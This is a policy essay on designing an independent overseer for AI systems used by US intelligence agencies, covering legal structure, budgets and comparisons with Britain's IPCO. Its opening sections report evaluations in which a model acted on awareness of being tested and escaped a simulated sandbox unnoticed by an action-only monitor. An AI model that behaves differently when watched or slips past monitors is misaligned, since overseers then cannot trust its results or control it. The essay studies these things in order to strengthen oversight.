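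A model that wonders whether it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. But Anthropic's own analysis linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) quotes these figures and criticizes the company for not estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behavior or in which direction. Without such an estimate, an overseer would also have difficulty deciding how far to trust a good result.

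AISI also tested how well models solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A reviewer who relies on a model's written reasoning may therefore miss more of what produced an answer.

In another experiment, researchers asked models to escape from a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45 percent of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The institute used a version without safeguards, and even that version refused to try in 64 percent of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The experiment gives reason to be wary of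 monitors that see only actions, but it doesn't measure how often models misbehave at work.

Overseers can test an AI model many times, changing one fact at a time, which they cannot do with a human analyst. To make the test hard to recognize, they can use real searches from the log instead of invented ones. The agency would have to keep each version of the model, because testing this month's version may show little about last year's errors.

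The overseer can use AI too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to have one frontier AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning. Suppose such a tool read all million search records inside the agency's secure site, and flagged a grave misuse 80 percent of the time and a proper search 0.3 percent of the time. It would pass about 3,000 records to human reviewers, as many as in the random sample, but the chance that the one grave misuse was among them would be 80 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

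Those accuracy rates are invented, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. An overseer could measure its tool's accuracy with planted violations. It should use a different model from the one under review, since two copies of the same model may miss the same things. The overseer would still need a random sample to find kinds of violation that the tool does not recognize. IPCO has begun to explore AI tools for its own work but has ruled out letting them make decisions.

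### The power to stop a program and the security to use it

An AI overseer with the FISA court's power to refuse approval would have much more influence than one that, like the Board, could only write reports.

But members who could halt a system would probably lose their protection from dismissal, because *Slaughter* lets the President remove commissioners who wield executive power. The ruling does not settle the question, since the Court's examples concerned power over private parties, and a body that stopped the NSA from using a model would be acting against a government agency. Yet deciding which tools spies and soldiers may use looks at least as executive as fining a company. Members of a body that only investigates and advises have a better claim to protection, but agencies can ignore their advice.

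Congress could try to avoid this choice by putting the overseer somewhere else.

| Where the overseer sits | What protects it | Main constitutional limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court of life-tenured judges | Only impeachment can remove a judge from the bench | Judges may rule on applications and cases, not manage programs |
| A body under Congress | The President cannot dismiss its head alone | It may investigate and report, but not carry out the law |
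| An executive board with for-cause protection | An explicit rule in the statute | Probably valid only if the board has no executive power |

Judges have the most secure jobs and can already refuse permission for surveillance. But in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court repeated that Congress generally may not give them executive or administrative duties that aren't judicial. A judge could decide whether an agency may use a model to search Americans' messages, which is like ruling on a warrant, but could hardly run an inspectorate or supervise a military targeting system. Britain can give one office both approval and inspection because its constitution doesn't separate the branches as strictly.

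The best existing example of a body under Congress is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a fifteen-year term, and Congress can remove the officeholder only by impeachment or by a joint resolution for listed causes. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down part of a budget law that let the Comptroller General determine spending cuts the President had to make. The Court reasoned that Congress cannot give executive power to an official it can remove. The GAO could therefore test an AI system and publish a critical report, but it could not switch the system off.

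An independent AI overseer's weak point would be access to records. The GAO can sue an agency for records, but not for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Congress could repeal that exception, though it would probably have to override a veto. Agencies might then argue that the Constitution lets the President decide who sees such secrets.

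An executive board could more easily work inside the agencies. But even if the law explicitly said its members could be removed only for cause, it would remain unclear whether the Constitution allows that limit, and a new AI overseer could not rely on the exception for the Federal Reserve in *Cook*. Congress could instead let a department head appoint the overseer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has twice upheld limits on removing certain officials appointed this way. The Court did not say in *Slaughter* whether those decisions still hold. The overseer would also answer to a department head who might run the programs it oversees.

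A better approach is to let one body find the facts and another stop the program. For surveillance, the overseer could send its findings to the FISA court, which already reviews the rules each year. The NSA stopped "about" collection after its inspector general's findings reached Judge Collyer in a similar way.

For other systems, Congress could let a program's funding expire each year unless an independent report on it had arrived. The statute, rather than the overseer, would then stop the program. A President who removed the overseer's members would put the program at risk, whereas removing the Board's members had no consequences for the surveillance agencies. Funding should depend only on whether the report arrives, even if it is unfavorable, because a binding verdict would bring back the problem in *Bowsher*. Congress would also need a substitute, such as an inspector general, to write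 the report if the overseer failed to. Congress repeatedly extended the deadline for Section 702, and it would have to resist doing the same here.

### Deadlines and money

The missed deadline for publishing the FISA court's March 2026 ruling had no effect on the program. Congress could make an AI program's renewal depend on publication of the overseer's report as well as on the report itself. The overseer could draft an unclassified version, and the agency could have 30 days to object to particular sentences and give reasons.

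The executive branch would still control most of the secrets. A body under Congress would have one more option, because House and Senate rules allow each chamber to disclose classified information over the President's objection, though they have rarely used that power.

Britain has no fixed publication date either. The Prime Minister decides, after consulting the commissioner's office, whether to publish the annual report in full. The report for 2023 appeared in May 2025, almost 17 months after the year ended, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025). The delay fell to about ten months for the 2025 report. The law does require the report to cover certain topics, including errors, funding and staffing, according to *Part 8 Oversight arrangements* (2019). An AI overseer's statute could similarly require it to report how many systems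 it knows of, how many it tested and which requests agencies refused.

Publishing a problem does not always get it fixed quickly. IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ in 2023 to review how they tracked memory sticks, laptops and similar devices, and both found that a considerable number were missing. In October 2026 IPCO was still "very concerned" about GCHQ, which put its losses in the thousands. GCHQ describes the problem as poor record-keeping and says it has acted on all the recommendations.

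An overseer also needs a budget that the agencies' political superiors cannot easily cut. Britain's Home Secretary both signs MI5's warrants and sets IPCO's budget. That budget was £15.31 million for 2025–26, about 4 percent less than the year before, although requests for communications data had risen by 31.5 percent since 2020. IPCO warned that more cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. Congress could reduce this risk by funding an AI overseer several years at a time.

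British commissioners serve three-year terms, and removing one requires a vote in both houses of Parliament, except in cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. But the terms are renewable, so a commissioner who wants another depends on the Prime Minister. A single longer term would avoid that dependence.

### Would oversight slow a race, leak secrets or lend false approval?

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum treats delay as a danger because rivals are adopting AI too. How much an overseer would slow an agency depends on when the overseer acts. At ten minutes each, the 3,000 checks would take 500 hours, about a quarter of one reviewer's working year. They would not delay any searches, because they would happen afterwards.

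Advance approval takes time. IPCO aims to decide urgent requests for communications data within six working hours. By April 2024, authorities were marking a quarter of their requests as urgent, more than double the share in 2019, and routine requests were waiting longer. IPCO found that some authorities were misusing the urgent label, and the share of urgent requests fell to 18 percent by November. An AI overseer should therefore reserve advance approval for new systems and major new uses. In a cyberattack that unfolds in minutes, the agency should be able to act first and report soon after.

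The race argument also depends on the systems working, but the telephone program ran for years and produced little of value. An overseer that exposed a useless AI program early would free people and computing power for a better one.

Every new reader of a secret adds some risk, because they might leak it or become a target for spies. A store of complete search logs would be especially attractive to a foreign government. The overseer should keep its copy inside the agency's secure site, under its own lock, and take out only its findings. A few dozen more people with clearances would add little to the millions who already have them. The leak that exposed the telephone program came from an NSA contractor, not from the court or the Board.

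The danger of false approval is harder to remove. The FISA court's approvals gave the telephone program undeserved credibility, even among the Board's dissenters. If an AI overseer tested three harmless systems and praised them, the public could put more trust in thirty others that the overseer never examined.

An independent AI overseer can limit the damage by stating in every report what share of the known systems it tested and where agencies refused it access. If the government removes those statements, members can resign publicly, as Lanny Davis did in 2007.
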